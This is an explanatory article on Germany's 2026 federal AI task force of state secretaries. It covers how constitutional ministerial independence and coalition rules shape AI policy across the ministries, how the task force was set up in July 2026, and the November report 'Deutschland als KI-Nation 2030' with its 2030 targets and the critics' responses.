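# The German federal government's AI task force of 2026

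## How AI policy is divided among Germany's federal ministries

The KI-Taskforce (KI is short for *künstliche Intelligenz*, or artificial intelligence) is a body of state secretaries, the highest officials in Germany's federal ministries below the political leadership. The federal government set it up in July 2026 to review and coordinate the AI measures its ministries already had under way. The Federal Ministry for Digital Affairs and State Modernisation (BMDS) leads the task force. On 2 November 2026 the government published the results as "Deutschland als KI-Nation 2030", a report with 18 key measures and targets for 2030.

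By the spring of 2026, at least eight of Germany's sixteen federal ministries were running AI measures, each largely on its own. The government therefore needed a stocktake of its own work, even though it had had a national AI strategy since 2018 and, more recently, a broader technology programme called the Hightech Agenda. The work was divided this way mostly because of the constitution and partly because of coalition politics.

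### Article 65 and the independence of ministers

Article 65 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, divides decision-making in the federal government among the chancellor, the ministers and the cabinet. The chancellor sets the general guidelines of policy and is responsible for them. Within those guidelines, each minister runs a department "independently and on his own responsibility" (English text from Legislationline). The cabinet, made up of the chancellor and all the ministers, settles disagreements between ministers.

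In daily government, the independence of ministers matters most. A minister who wants to fund an AI advice centre does not normally need the chancellor's permission, as long as parliament has put the money in that ministry's budget. It is less clear how far the chancellor can intervene in a ministry. The federal agency for civic education (bpb) teaches that the chancellor cannot intervene directly in how ministers run their offices. *Richtlinienkompetenz des Bundeskanzlers* (2009), a note by the Bundestag's research service, gives the chancellor slightly more room, saying that the guideline power may extend to an individual instruction to a minister on fundamental or especially important questions. A minister who thought the instruction went too far could in theory go to the Federal Constitutional Court. In practice, the chancellor can propose the minister's dismissal to the federal president,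 who has to comply.

The chancellor therefore has considerable power to set a basic direction, but that power is little help in finding out which of four ministries pays for which advice centre. The cabinet decides by majority and can outvote the chancellor. Neither a chancellor's guideline nor a cabinet decision can override the finance minister's right to refuse spending outside the budget.

The present coalition of the Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian sister party (CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) has made it harder to settle disputes by cabinet vote. Their coalition agreement, *Verantwortung für Deutschland* (2025), promises that no partner will be outvoted in cabinet. The ministries that matter for AI are divided among all three parties, so a dispute between, say, a CSU research minister and an SPD labour minister can end only in agreement.

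State secretaries, who manage the ministries from day to day, do much of the work of reaching such agreements and settle many disputes before they reach a minister. Under the coalition agreement, each minister has the right to propose the state secretaries for his or her own ministry, so their loyalty is to that minister. A state secretary can order the divisions in his or her own ministry to list their AI projects, but can only request such a list from another ministry.

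### Which ministry does what

Chancellor Friedrich Merz created the Digital Ministry on 6 May 2025 from parts of five other ministries and of his own office. He did so through the *Organisationserlass des Bundeskanzlers* (2025), a decree published in the federal law gazette. Karsten Wildberger, a former company manager, heads the ministry. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) welcomed its creation as a first for Germany and a long-overdue step.

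Merz did not, however, put AI as a whole into the new ministry. By the same decree he moved the Hightech Agenda and several other technology tasks from the Economy Ministry to the Research Ministry. A year later the government published a roadmap for AI, Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), with 25 milestones and the responsible ministries beside nearly all of them. The decree, the roadmap and the coalition agreement together give roughly this division:

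| Ministry | Party | Part in AI policy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research, Technology and Space | CSU | Hightech Agenda; AI research centres; AI gigafactories (very large computing centres under an EU scheme); SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation |
| Economic Affairs and Energy | CDU | AI in industry and in small and medium-sized firms; start-ups |
| Digital Affairs and State Modernisation | CDU | Carrying out the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI; digital infrastructure, data law and digital sovereignty; most federal IT |
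| Interior | CSU | Police and security agencies, including their special requirements for government networks |
| Defence | SPD | The armed forces and their IT |
| Labour and Social Affairs | SPD | AI at the workplace; skills of employees |
| Justice and Consumer Protection | SPD | Consumer protection online; until May 2025 also the lead on the EU AI Act |
| Health | CDU | Health data for training AI; AI in medical care |

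The Research Ministry has the broadest role. The Health Ministry is the only ministry listed for the eight milestones on health care. Of the other 17, the Research Ministry is listed for 15 and the Digital Ministry for eight. One of the two without the Research Ministry belongs to SPRIND, which comes under that ministry and is supposed to get at least three European laboratories for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) up and running by 2028.

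The ministries overlap most clearly in the help they offer small and medium-sized firms. A machine builder with eighty employees that wants to try out AI can turn to the Economy Ministry's Mittelstand-Digital centres, which teach digitalisation, AI and cybersecurity. It can also turn to the Research Ministry's AI service centres, which belong to the same support network as the providers of computing power, or to the Labour Ministry's *Zukunftszentren* ("centres for the future"). The EU and the German states add centres of their own. In the roadmap, the government acknowledges the problem and plans to connect these services more closely.

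The Labour Ministry alone runs more than one such service. Since 2020 it has had an AI Observatory, which studies how AI affects work and develops tools for firms and works councils. The Observatory's programme includes the KI-Studios, two fixed showrooms in Munich and Stuttgart and two vans that visit companies, where staff demonstrate uses of AI in, for instance, making precision screws, organising care work or planning a building site. According to the government's answer to a parliamentary question, *Denkfabrik Digitale Arbeitsgemeinschaft* (2025), the studios held 250 events and reached more than 2,300 firms between early 2023 and the end of 2024. These figures give little indication of how many of those firms went on to use AI.

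Three ministries also share responsibility for data centres with the Länder and the EU. The Digital Ministry is responsible for digital infrastructure, the Research Ministry for the gigafactories, and the Economy Ministry for energy. The government wants to at least double Germany's computing capacity by 2030, and at least quadruple its capacity for AI and high-performance computing. The Digital and Economy Ministries also share the de:hub initiative, a network of start-up hubs with two AI hubs in Karlsruhe and Saarbrücken.

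Some subjects, such as cybersecurity, are split between ministries. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the main cybersecurity agency, stayed with the Interior Ministry in 2025, as the certification company GUTcert noted in *Neues Ministerium für Digitalisierung und Staatsmodernisierung (BMDS)*. The Digital Ministry took over cybersecurity within the federal administration. An AI system that finds weaknesses in government software would concern both ministries, and the Defence Ministry too if the software belongs to the armed forces.

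None of the roadmap's 25 milestones lists the Interior, Defence or Justice Ministry, although these are among the ministries with the most at stake in security and law. They may still have AI projects, since the roadmap serves a research and technology programme in which police or military applications would be out of place. The roadmap was the most detailed federal plan for AI and was only weeks old when the government decided on the task force.

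According to a paper in the Bundestag's printed series, Germany repeatedly abstained on major EU digital laws, or had no agreed position, because several ministries shared the lead. This criticism concerns earlier years and digital law in general. Responsibility for the AI Act moved to a single ministry in 2025, which removes one source of such problems, but other ministries still have a say. The Labour Ministry, for example, took part in negotiating the AI Act and in drafting the German law to implement it.

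Ministries can also pool their work voluntarily. In Civic Coding, a programme for AI projects that serve the common good, the Labour, Environment and Family Ministries run a jointly funded office, with the Digital Ministry as a partner. The programme gave start-up support to 79 projects at the idea stage. It is small, and no ministry had to give up a large budget to join.

### Who has power over other ministries

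On paper, the Digital Ministry has one strong power, which is that all significant IT spending by the direct federal administration needs its consent. Merz exempted the Defence Ministry's entire portfolio, the police and security tasks of the Interior Ministry, the foreign intelligence service and the tax administration, and left the details to an agreement. The power covers what ministries buy for themselves, such as an AI assistant for their own staff. Research grants, advice centres for firms and subsidies for start-ups are not IT spending by the administration, so Wildberger cannot use this power to stop them or even to insist on seeing them.

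The Federal Chancellery, whose head has the rank of a federal minister, coordinates the ministries. Under the coalition agreement, a ministry planning a cabinet proposal must first submit it to the Chancellery and, at the same time, to the ministry that coordinates the SPD's side of the government. The Chancellery normally has five working days to check whether the proposal fits the coalition agreement. If no answer comes by then, the ministry may start consulting other ministries. The head of the Chancellery also leads a weekly meeting of state secretaries that tries to settle disputes over EU business early.

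This early check covers bills and strategies, but not grant programmes that ministries never take to cabinet. Many of the smaller AI measures are presumably programmes of this kind. The Chancellery also lost some of its expertise in 2025, when responsibility for basic questions of digital policy moved to the Digital Ministry.

The National Security Council is newer and, within its field, more powerful. The cabinet established it as a cabinet committee on 27 August 2025, according to the government's notice to the Bundestag, *Einsetzung des Kabinettausschusses Nationaler Sicherheitsrat und Geschäftsordnung des Nationalen Sicherheitsrates* (2025). It replaced the Federal Security Council, which had dealt with arms exports. According to the Federal Chancellery's *The National Security Council*, its purpose is to close the gaps between internal, external, economic and digital security. The chancellor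 chairs it, and the head of the Chancellery is a member, along with the ministers of finance, the interior, foreign affairs, defence, the economy, justice, digital affairs and development.

The Bundesregierung's *Geschäftsordnung des Nationalen Sicherheitsrates* (2026), the rules of procedure for the National Security Council, sets out the council's powers. The council can take final decisions unless the Basic Law or a federal law requires the full cabinet to decide. Ministers must inform it of especially important security measures in their departments and give it the information it needs, with exceptions for intelligence sources and methods. It can form committees of several ministries to prepare decisions and can bring in outside experts. The head of the Chancellery leads a standing preparatory committee, which normally has one state secretary from each member ministry.

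That duty to inform is the closest thing in this system to a right to know what other ministries are doing, and it helps to explain why the government in November 2026 named the council as the body that had set up the task force. But the duty covers security policy, which would have to be read broadly to include an advice centre for small firms. The research, labour and health ministers are not permanent members of the council and attend when it discusses something in their field. The chair may also classify the council's meetings and minutes, up to the highest level of secrecy, so outsiders cannot count on seeing what it decided.

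### The "AI nation" and the chancellor's Strategy Group

The political aim came from the coalition agreement. Among their plans for the economy, the three parties wrote "Wir etablieren Deutschland als KI-Nation" ("We will establish Germany as an AI nation"). They defined this as massive investment in cloud and AI infrastructure and in the combination of AI with robotics. The passage contains no sum, date or measure of success, and it does not put any ministry in charge.

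The coalition agreement is more specific elsewhere. The parties wanted at least one of the European AI gigafactories in Germany, and they wanted to implement the AI Act in a way that favoured innovation and limited bureaucracy. They also promised support for "AI Safety" in half a sentence on developing key technologies, using the English term without defining it. The government can check whether it has met the gigafactory goal, but "AI nation" was a poor basis for setting priorities, though a good coalition slogan, because every ministry could count its own programme as a contribution.

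The chancellor's Strategy Group for Technology and Innovation had already discussed AI across ministries before the task force existed. It first met on 6 November 2025, mainly to discuss AI and the defence industry. Its members talked about how fast AI was developing and what it could do for productivity in science, business and public administration. The group discussed AI and the defence industry again at a second meeting, which the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition reported on in March in *Strategy Group for Technology and Innovation Consults on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

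The Greens in parliament asked what the government's strategy group for technology and innovation could do, and the government replied in the Bundestag's *Arbeitsweise, Zusammensetzung und Ziele des „Strategiekreises für Technologie und Innovation“* (2026). The permanent members from the government are the chancellor, the head of the Chancellery and the ministers for the economy, research and finance. The digital minister is not a permanent member but can be invited. Eight people from science and business serve in a personal capacity on a steering committee. They include the founder of the translation company DeepL, a co-founder of the vaccine maker BioNTech and the president of the Fraunhofer research organisation. The group meets when needed, does not have to report to parliament and makes no decisions on government action. It sends recommendations to the ministries, which examine them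 and decide what to do.

This arrangement is much more useful for hearing what a founder or research director thinks Germany should do next than for a stocktake, since the steering committee's members do not run any ministry's budget and cannot tell its divisions to report. State secretaries can do that within their own ministries. They would also have to negotiate if two ministries turned out to be paying for the same thing, although under Article 65 none of them could force another ministry to give way.

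## The July 2026 decision to set up the task force

The public learned of the task force on Wednesday, 1 July 2026, when the news organisation Politico reported that state secretaries in several ministries had received a letter inviting them to a first meeting the next evening. Politico's German newsletter on technology and AI for professional readers had also obtained the agenda. The news agency dts summarised both documents early that Wednesday morning in Unternehmen-Heute's *Bundesregierung gründet KI-Taskforce*. The agency dpa-AFX published its own report, *'Politico': Bundesregierung will KI-Taskforce einsetzen* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about the plan as it stood in July comes from Politico's reporting on the letter and agenda.

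### A stocktake, then alignment by October

Under the letter, the task force was to compile a comprehensive stocktake of the federal government's existing AI measures and, by October, bring them into line with one another. According to the letter, this would help the government reach the common goal of an "AI nation" faster and more fully, and would require focused coordination, pooled resources and more efficient management of AI policy across the government.

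The stocktake is much easier than alignment, since each state secretary can order it within their own ministry. Alignment requires a ministry to change or give up a programme, and under Article 65 its minister has to agree. The passages dts reported contain no procedure for cases where two ministries run similar services and both want to keep them. "Pooling of resources" could mean a small shared office like Civic Coding's, or moving money from one ministry's budget to another's, which would be far harder to agree on.

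The dts report also doesn't mention new programmes, extra money or targets for 2030. By November the task force's job had grown. Hesse (2026), in *Deutschland will zur KI-Nation werden*, a news article on the finished report, wrote that the task force had recorded the ministries' existing activities and identified where more action was necessary. The most detailed account of the procedure is in Grams IT's *KI-Nation 2030* (2026), a critical blog post by Christian Grams, who read the whole government report. He describes working groups that spent the months until autumn on a *Zielbild*, a description of what Germany should be by 2030.

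Some growth of this kind was probably unavoidable, because sixteen ministries can hardly align their measures without knowing the goal, and the coalition agreement contained no usable definition of "AI nation". The letter was written as if the ministries already shared that goal. Four months later, as Grams IT points out, the government conceded in its report that the ministries had so far lacked a common understanding of the term.

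### Who sat on the task force

Every federal ministry was to send one state secretary, which made the task force broader than any earlier arrangement for AI. It included the three ministries missing from the AI roadmap (Interior, Defence and Justice) and those without a permanent place on the National Security Council, such as Research, Labour and Health.

The Digital Ministry led the task force. The July dts report named only the ministry, and the November accounts add that Markus Richter, one of its state secretaries, was in charge. Judged by the size of a ministry's own AI work, the Research Ministry would have been the more obvious choice. A lead ministry with fewer programmes of its own may find it easier to be accepted as a broker, but it also has less to offer other ministries in negotiations. Richter held the same rank as the colleagues whose work he was supposed to coordinate.

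Nobody from outside the federal government belonged to the task force. The digital rights organisation Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie criticised this in *Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie* (2026), describing the federal ministries as being in conversation with themselves and arguing that the result shows it. The criticism is not very strong for the job set out in the July letter. Only the ministries know what they are running and what it costs, and an association or a company would have had little to add to an internal inventory. The criticism is stronger for the wider job that the task force ended up doing, because the targets for how many firms and citizens should use AI by 2030 and the plans that depend on the Länder concern people who were not included in the task force.

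On 29 June, two days before the Politico report, the German AI industry association, KI Bundesverband, updated its entry *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026) in the Bundestag's lobby register. Among other things, the entry called for a national task force on AI and cybersecurity with members from business and science. It would have had a narrower scope than the government's task force and a more mixed membership, though the government could already consult people from business and science through the chancellor's Strategy Group.

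### The agenda for 2 July

The state secretaries were to meet on Thursday evening in the Federal Chancellery. According to the agenda, the meeting was to set the framework for further coordination. The agenda listed an *AI-Lagebild*, an assessment of the current situation in AI, followed by stocktakes from the individual ministries. The state secretaries were also to discuss AI in foreign and security policy and hear about progress on the concept for an AI safety institute.

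If each of the sixteen ministries had presented its measures for ten minutes, the presentations alone would have taken two hours and forty minutes. In one evening, the meeting can therefore have done little more than start the stocktake, and it presumably left the detailed work to the working groups.

The last two items on the first agenda, the AI safety institute and foreign policy, were not needed for an inventory of advice centres and research grants. By including them, the organisers treated AI as a security matter from the start, alongside the industrial and research policy that fills the roadmap. The National Security Council had decided on 8 June to establish the institute (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*), but its permanent legal form was still open.

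### Working groups and timetable

Below the state secretaries, officials from the ministries were to work in five groups: frontier AI, AI safety, AI infrastructure, AI and society, and AI application. The safety group's German name, *KI-Sicherheit*, does not make clear whether it was mainly about the safety of AI systems or security against attacks, since *Sicherheit* means both. The Digital Ministry was to have a member in every group and coordinate them all. This gave it an overview that no other ministry was certain to have, and probably more influence over the result than it would have had from chairing a meeting of equals.

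The groups had a tight timetable of just under thirteen weeks, from the first meeting to the end of September, and most of it fell during the summer holidays.

| Step | Plan in July | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First meeting | 2 July, in the Chancellery | Work began on 2 July |
| Working groups | Five | Six |
| Short interim report | End of August | Unclear whether the government published it |
| Results of the working groups | End of September | Ready by autumn |
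| Measures aligned | October | Joint government report in October |
| Settled position of the government | Digital Summit in November | Report published on 2 November, the first day of the summit |

The sixth group was most likely about talent, meaning the training and recruitment of AI specialists. Grams IT mentions six groups without listing them, but five of the report's six parts have the names of the groups planned in July, and the other is called "AI talent". It is not known when the ministries added the group or who asked for it. A separate group made obvious sense, because the ministries would otherwise have had to divide the subject among the other five.

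What happened to the interim report is harder to establish. Grams IT describes the procedure as going straight from the working groups to the joint report in October, and Hesse does not mention an interim report either. The ministries may have written one for internal use. dts reported plans for a "short" interim report but did not say whether it would be published. On 31 August, the last day of the period set for the interim report, the government formally announced the AI safety institute, but this followed from the council's decision in June.

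The government published the joint report in time for the summit, the deadline that mattered most to it. It had about five weeks from the end of September to turn the groups' results into a text that all the ministries could accept, which under the coalition's rules required agreement among three parties. According to Grams IT, officials also used the report to prepare messages specifically for the summit, and he takes this as a sign that the report was partly meant for that purpose. The July plan set a more demanding goal for the summit, a "stringente KI-Aufstellung innerhalb der Bundesregierung", roughly a coherent line-up on AI within the federal government. The report shows that the ministries could agree on a text, but it is weaker evidence that they have changed any of their overlapping programmes.

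The July timetable ended with the summit. The task force has since become a longer-lasting body, and its state secretaries are now to meet at least once a quarter to check progress, according to Hesse.

### The developments behind the letter

According to the letter, the reason for acting at that moment was that the "technological and geopolitical developments" of the preceding weeks and months had underlined the paramount importance of AI for the security and competitiveness of Germany and Europe. dts did not report which developments these were. The reasons in the November coverage are general, above all the growing gap between Germany and the two leading AI countries, the United States and China.

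On the technological side, the best guess is AI-assisted cyberattacks. According to Pralle and colleagues, the National Security Council's decision of 8 June seems to have been mainly about the cybersecurity challenges that advanced AI models pose for Germany. The KI Bundesverband gave a similar reason in its entry of 29 June. It wanted Germany to prepare for AI-supported attacks that had become technically possible, and to build its own systems for detecting, analysing and repelling them. Officials and the industry were therefore worried about such attacks in the four weeks before the letter became public, though the letter's author may have had something else in mind.

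There is less evidence about the geopolitical side. In the same entry, the KI Bundesverband calls dependence on non-European countries for security-critical models strategically unacceptable, which ties the cyber problem to foreign policy. The council also discussed crisis preparations at its June meeting and decided to review the laws that allow the state to secure essential supplies in an emergency, as reported in *Nationaler Sicherheitsrat will KI-Sicherheitsinstitut gründen* (2026). Both concerns are consistent with the letter, but so are several others.

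AI was much discussed in German politics that week. The news site that carried the dts report also had headlines about a Bundesbank warning that AI could endanger financial stability and a demand by the Greens for €100 billion of investment in AI. The government's own measures were scattered over many ministries, which would have made it hard to answer the Greens with a figure. It therefore also had a domestic reason to take stock of them, which may or may not have influenced the decision.

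### Chancellery or National Security Council?

The sources disagree about who set up the task force. On 1 July, dts wrote that the Federal Chancellery had decided to set it up, while dpa-AFX attributed the plan to the federal government as a whole. On 2 November, dpa wrote in the Pforzheimer Zeitung's *«Zeitfenster schließt sich bald»* (2026) that the National Security Council had set it up in the summer. Grams IT also says that the council commissioned it.

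The two November accounts are less independent of each other than they look, because both writers had the government's report. They are still the better evidence on which body formally commissioned the task force, because they reflect the government's own description of its origin, whereas the July reports relied on an invitation and an agenda. None of the passages that dts quoted word for word from the letter identifies the body that took the decision. The Chancellery hosted the meeting and may well have sent the invitations, but neither would mean that it commissioned the task force.

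The two versions are also easy to reconcile. The coalition agreement, as quoted in a position paper by the digital industry association Bitkom (2025), provided for a National Security Council "im Bundeskanzleramt" (in the Federal Chancellery). If the council decided to set up a task force, the Chancellery would be the natural place to organise the first meeting from, and a journalist who saw only the invitation could reasonably have named the Chancellery.

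Most likely, the council commissioned the task force, the Chancellery then called the state secretaries together, and the Digital Ministry took over the work. The date of the council's decision is unclear, as dpa places it only "in the summer". The council could have made it on 8 June, together with the decision on the AI safety institute, or at another meeting before July. The Chancellery may also have started the task force itself, with the council endorsing it afterwards. Because the chair can classify the council's minutes, outsiders may not be able to confirm the date or the sequence for some time.

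Whether the task force acts for the council makes some practical difference. Ministers have a duty to inform the council, so a task force acting for it could ask the Interior or Defence Ministry for its AI projects with more authority than one relying on an invitation alone. This would help less with civilian programmes, even under the broad view of security that Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, urged in Bitkom's *Sicherheitsrat muss Cyberraum in den Blick nehmen* (2025), as the cabinet prepared to adopt the council's rules. The coalition agreement also says that the council will work "im Rahmen des Ressortprinzips", that is, within the independence of the ministries.

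## What the task force reported in November 2026

The government published the task force's results as a 39-page report, available on its website and the Digital Ministry's. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger presented it at the Digital Summit. In *Kein Bericht, ein Arbeitsauftrag* ("Not a report but a work order"), an article in the public-sector newspaper Behörden Spiegel, Menzel (2026) calls it the task force's first joint roadmap. The report describes the Germany the ministries want by 2030, sets out measures for getting there, and includes tables of indicators for checking progress.

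### How the government describes Germany's position

The government openly acknowledges in the report that Germany is far behind. In 2025 private investors put about $286 billion into AI in the United States and $3.9 billion into AI in Germany. Grams IT compared the American figure with the $285.9 billion in Stanford University's AI Index and calculated that the United States invests about 73 times as much as Germany. The United States has roughly four times as many people, so the ratio per person is closer to 18.

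These figures leave out public money, which matters a great deal in China. Grams IT cites a Bloomberg report that China plans to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) of state funds over five years on a nationwide network of AI data centres. In its introduction, the government compares US and Chinese investment in computing infrastructure with the EU's entire annual budget and, according to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, puts the investment well above that budget.

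The government also argues that AI is developing too fast for the state, its citizens and most companies to keep up. It considers the next 12 to 18 months especially important, a period ending between November 2027 and May 2028. It sees a danger of *Fremdbestimmung*, or others deciding for Germany, if the country does not master and shape the technology in time. The Pforzheimer Zeitung headlined its dpa story with a quotation about a window of time that will soon close.

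This urgency fits poorly with the plan's dates. The targets that Grams IT lists are all for 2030, more than two years after the critical period ends, so a ministry can learn little from them about what it has to finish by the spring of 2028.

### What the government means by an AI nation

The government took a year and a half to define the "AI nation" the coalition parties had promised. The goal is now to become a "sovereign AI nation" by 2030 and narrow the gap to the United States and China by then, according to the news story *Bundesregierung legt neuen KI-Fahrplan vor* (2026). Sovereignty here means being able to use and shape AI without depending on a single foreign supplier or state. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie finds the wish for sovereignty throughout the report, including in four lines of action on AI models.

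Narrowing the gap is a modest aim, and whether Germany achieves it will depend on how the gap is measured. Suppose private AI investment doubled in Germany by 2030 and grew by half in the United States. The ratio of American to German investment would fall from 73 to about 55, but the difference would grow from $282 billion to more than $420 billion.

The government sees openings for Germany in highly specialised models for industry, in robotics and in industrial firms' data, and does not plan to compete everywhere. Grams IT, otherwise a harsh critic, considers this a good answer to where a country with much less money could still lead. The plan also keeps part of the coalition agreement, which already included combining AI with robotics.

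The rest of the description covers six dimensions: society, safety, application, infrastructure, frontier AI and talent. In application, the government wants AI to spread through business and public administration. Under infrastructure, it wants powerful, independent computing capacity, and under frontier AI, secure access to the most advanced models. The talent dimension covers training and recruiting specialists and keeping them in the long term. For safety and society, Hesse names safe use, human control and a share in the technology's benefits for everyone.

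The six dimensions do not carry equal weight in the measures. Society is officially the framework for the whole plan, but the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie found little about it in the list of measures, which it describes as clearly focused on industrial policy. Menzel similarly lists the priorities as computing power, capable models and, above all, getting AI into wide use.

### The key measures

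The government puts 18 key measures first, while stating that they involve no decision on funding. They belong to a wider set of projects in the report, many of which the ministries were already pursuing. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie names the following, without separating the key measures from the rest:

- the AI safety institute, which the government had announced in August;
- the AI gigafactories, for which the Research Ministry is responsible;
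- the strategy for data centres, a field that belongs mainly to the Digital Ministry;
- IPCEI programmes, under which EU countries may jointly subsidise large projects of common European interest;
- Plattform Industrie 4.0, a network of government, companies, unions and researchers for digital manufacturing;
- data spaces, in which organisations share data under agreed rules;
- a wider range of suppliers for semiconductor production;
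- partnerships with individual countries;
- simpler immigration for skilled workers;
- several smaller funding programmes;
- the implementation of EU laws on cybersecurity.

These projects differ so much that they will be hard to judge by one standard. It is easy to see whether a gigafactory is running, but much harder to say when Germany has diversified its chip suppliers enough or whether a partnership with another country has made any difference.

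Some measures are also more clearly connected to the 2030 targets than others. The data centre strategy and the gigafactories should directly increase computing capacity, which is one of the targets. The connection is looser for the government's goal of having more than half of small and medium-sized firms use AI. Data spaces and funding programmes can make AI more useful or cheaper for a firm, but its owner still has to decide that using it is worth the effort.

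### The targets for 2030

Grams IT counted 46 indicators, or quantities that the government will track, in the report's tables. Some have no target value to reach by 2030, so they can show whether things are improving but not whether the government has missed a target.

The table below shows the main targets as Grams IT lists them. The last column shows whose decisions will matter most, judging by how Germany divides responsibilities.

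| Subject | Target for 2030 | Who mainly decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | At least 80% use AI | The companies |
| Small and medium-sized firms | At least 55% use AI | The firms |
| Economic output | At least 10% is AI-based | Companies of all sizes |
| Federal authorities | At least 90% have one or more AI applications in productive use | The federal ministries |
| Population | At least 80% use AI in everyday life | Individual people |
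| AI data centre capacity | 300% growth compared with 2025 | Investors, with public support |
| Time needed for a data centre | At most 2.5 years from application to operation | Authorities, builders and grid operators |
| Frontier AI laboratories | Germany takes part in at least three European ones | The federal government and its European partners |

The federal government directly controls only one of these outcomes, the use of AI in its own authorities. It can influence the others with money, laws and advice. Several also depend on the Länder and municipalities, for which the targets are not binding.

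#### Data centres

Growth of 300% between 2025 and 2030 would quadruple capacity, which requires average growth of about 32% a year. The figure matches the AI roadmap from earlier in 2026, in which the government already wanted to at least quadruple capacity for AI and high-performance computing.

How hard it is to quadruple data centre capacity depends on how capacity is measured. Operators often use electrical power, but capacity can also be measured by the number of calculations the chips perform. Newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity, so Germany could quadruple its computing power with much less than four times the electricity. Quadrupling the data centres' electrical power would require far more new sites and grid connections.

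The limit of two and a half years covers both the permits and the construction. An operator that needs the full time would have to apply by the middle of 2028 to open a data centre by the end of 2030. The limit runs from the application, so an operator could first spend two years looking for a site with enough electricity and still meet it. If the limit applies to every project rather than to the average, a single lawsuit by neighbours could be enough to miss the target.

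#### Use of AI

The targets for companies, authorities and the population measure how widely AI has spread, but they are a poor measure of how much it changes. A federal authority counts if it has just one application in productive use, meaning in regular work and not just in a trial. An agency with thousands of employees would count equally whether a single division used a translation program every day or the agency had reorganised all its casework around AI. Reaching 90% would show that hardly any authority had avoided AI entirely, which is useful to know but a low bar for 2030.

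The figure for companies also depends on what counts as using AI. If an accountant in a firm of eighty people uses a chatbot to draft letters, the firm would be an AI user under a broad definition but not under a strict one. That difference could easily decide whether Germany reaches 55%. The same problem affects the figure for the population, since many people use AI in navigation, translation or search without thinking of it as AI.

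The target for economic output is the hardest to interpret. If all the output of a company that uses AI counted as AI-based, Germany would pass 10% long before 80% of its large companies used AI, and the target would add nothing to the others. If only the additional value that AI creates counted, the target would be very ambitious, and statisticians would have to estimate what each company would have produced without AI. The number is of little use for guiding policy until the government settles on a method between these two.

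The targets for use don't depend on where the AI comes from, so companies, authorities and citizens could meet all of them with American models. Germany would then be more of an AI nation by these measures without being more sovereign. The target for European frontier laboratories comes closest to measuring sovereignty. It resembles the roadmap's plan for SPRIND, the innovation agency, to get at least three such laboratories running by 2028. However, "taking part" could mean anything from hosting a laboratory to paying a small share of its costs.

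### Quarterly meetings and monitoring

According to Hesse, a monitoring system will accompany the state secretaries' quarterly meetings so that they can make adjustments where necessary. At that pace, they will meet at least four to six times in the period the government considers especially important, and about sixteen times by the end of 2030.

The meetings will probably be more useful for tracking the measures than for tracking the indicators. Figures on how many companies or people use AI usually come from yearly surveys, so the state secretaries would have no new figures to discuss at three out of four meetings. But they can ask every three months whether a ministry has submitted a bill or found a site. Having to explain the same delay repeatedly to fifteen colleagues gives a state secretary some reason to deal with it, even though none of those colleagues can give him or her an order.

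This arrangement has two weaknesses. First, the people checking progress run the ministries being checked, and the task force has no outside members. Second, "adjustments" can mean either strengthening a measure that is not working or lowering its target. Outsiders could tell which had happened only if the government regularly published the monitoring results alongside the original targets.

The target year of 2030 is also a problem because, as the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie points out, it falls one year after the current legislative term ends. The next government will have its own ministers and state secretaries and may drop the task force, change the indicators or abandon the phrase "AI nation". Voters can judge the present coalition only on its progress by 2029, which makes it more serious that the main targets have no earlier dates.

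### Whether the government published the stocktake

The task force carried out the stocktake called for in the July letter. It is unclear whether the government has published the list of existing measures. Hesse links to the full report but mentions no separate inventory.

Part of its content is public anyway, because the report includes many existing projects. But the report selects projects that support the 2030 goals, whereas an inventory would list the responsible ministry, cost, duration and users of every programme, including small ones and those that have achieved little. The Interior and Defence Ministries would have good reasons to keep some of their entries secret, but those reasons would not apply to grants and advice for companies.

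The civilian part would be the most useful to outsiders. A trade association could use it to see whether different ministries' advice centres still offer similar help to the same firms, and what each centre costs.

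## Three views of the plan

The critics quoted in the coverage of the plan disagree with the government over how much to do and in what order, but none of them wants Germany to do without AI. The government wants to speed up now and coordinate better. The Greens and an expert commission at the Economy Ministry had already asked for far more money and buying power. Digital rights groups and an open-source business association want the state to settle first what AI should be used for and under which rules.

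### The government: master the technology first

The government's argument starts from how widely AI can be used. *Im Takt der Wirtschaft* (Leisegang 2026), a critical commentary on netzpolitik.org, quotes the task force's description of AI as the defining "general-purpose technology" of the century. The government expects AI to revive weak growth, help an ageing society work more efficiently and make up for a shortage of skilled workers. Chancellor Merz said in his speech at the Digital Summit that AI would make it possible to increasingly automate problem-solving in every area of society. If so, falling behind in AI would be worse than losing a single industry, because it would make carmakers, hospitals and tax offices less productive all at once.

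Companies' own answers give this some support. In *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026), a survey published in September by the digital industry association Bitkom, 57% of firms said they used AI, almost three times as many as two years earlier. Most of the firms using AI said they had become more competitive. One firm in three saw AI as a threat to its existence, and nine in ten thought they were only at the beginning.

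The government believes that Germany has a strong starting position, especially in research, but that the gap to the United States and China could keep growing, according to the dpa story in the Pforzheimer Zeitung. It therefore considers the next 12 to 18 months decisive. dpa quotes no calculation behind this period, but the period is consistent with the government's limit of two and a half years for data centres, under which an operator may have to apply by mid-2028 to open by the end of 2030. Decisions about such slow projects do have to come early if they are to affect Germany's position in 2030.

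In the government's view, a country that misses this period would lose income and come to depend on decisions made abroad. For example, a foreign supplier could raise its prices or withdraw a model, or a foreign government could restrict exports. Economy minister Katherina Reiche had made a similar case in April in her foreword to the expert commission's report. She defined sovereignty as the ability to build infrastructure and help write the rules, and rejected the idea that it means isolation.

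Reiche also argued that Germany can catch up. Investment in large data centre projects reached about €12 billion in 2025. Founders set up a record of more than 3,500 start-ups that year, and the share of start-ups connected to AI had more than tripled in three years to 27%. The government wants the number of AI start-ups to triple by 2030, which would require this growth to continue.

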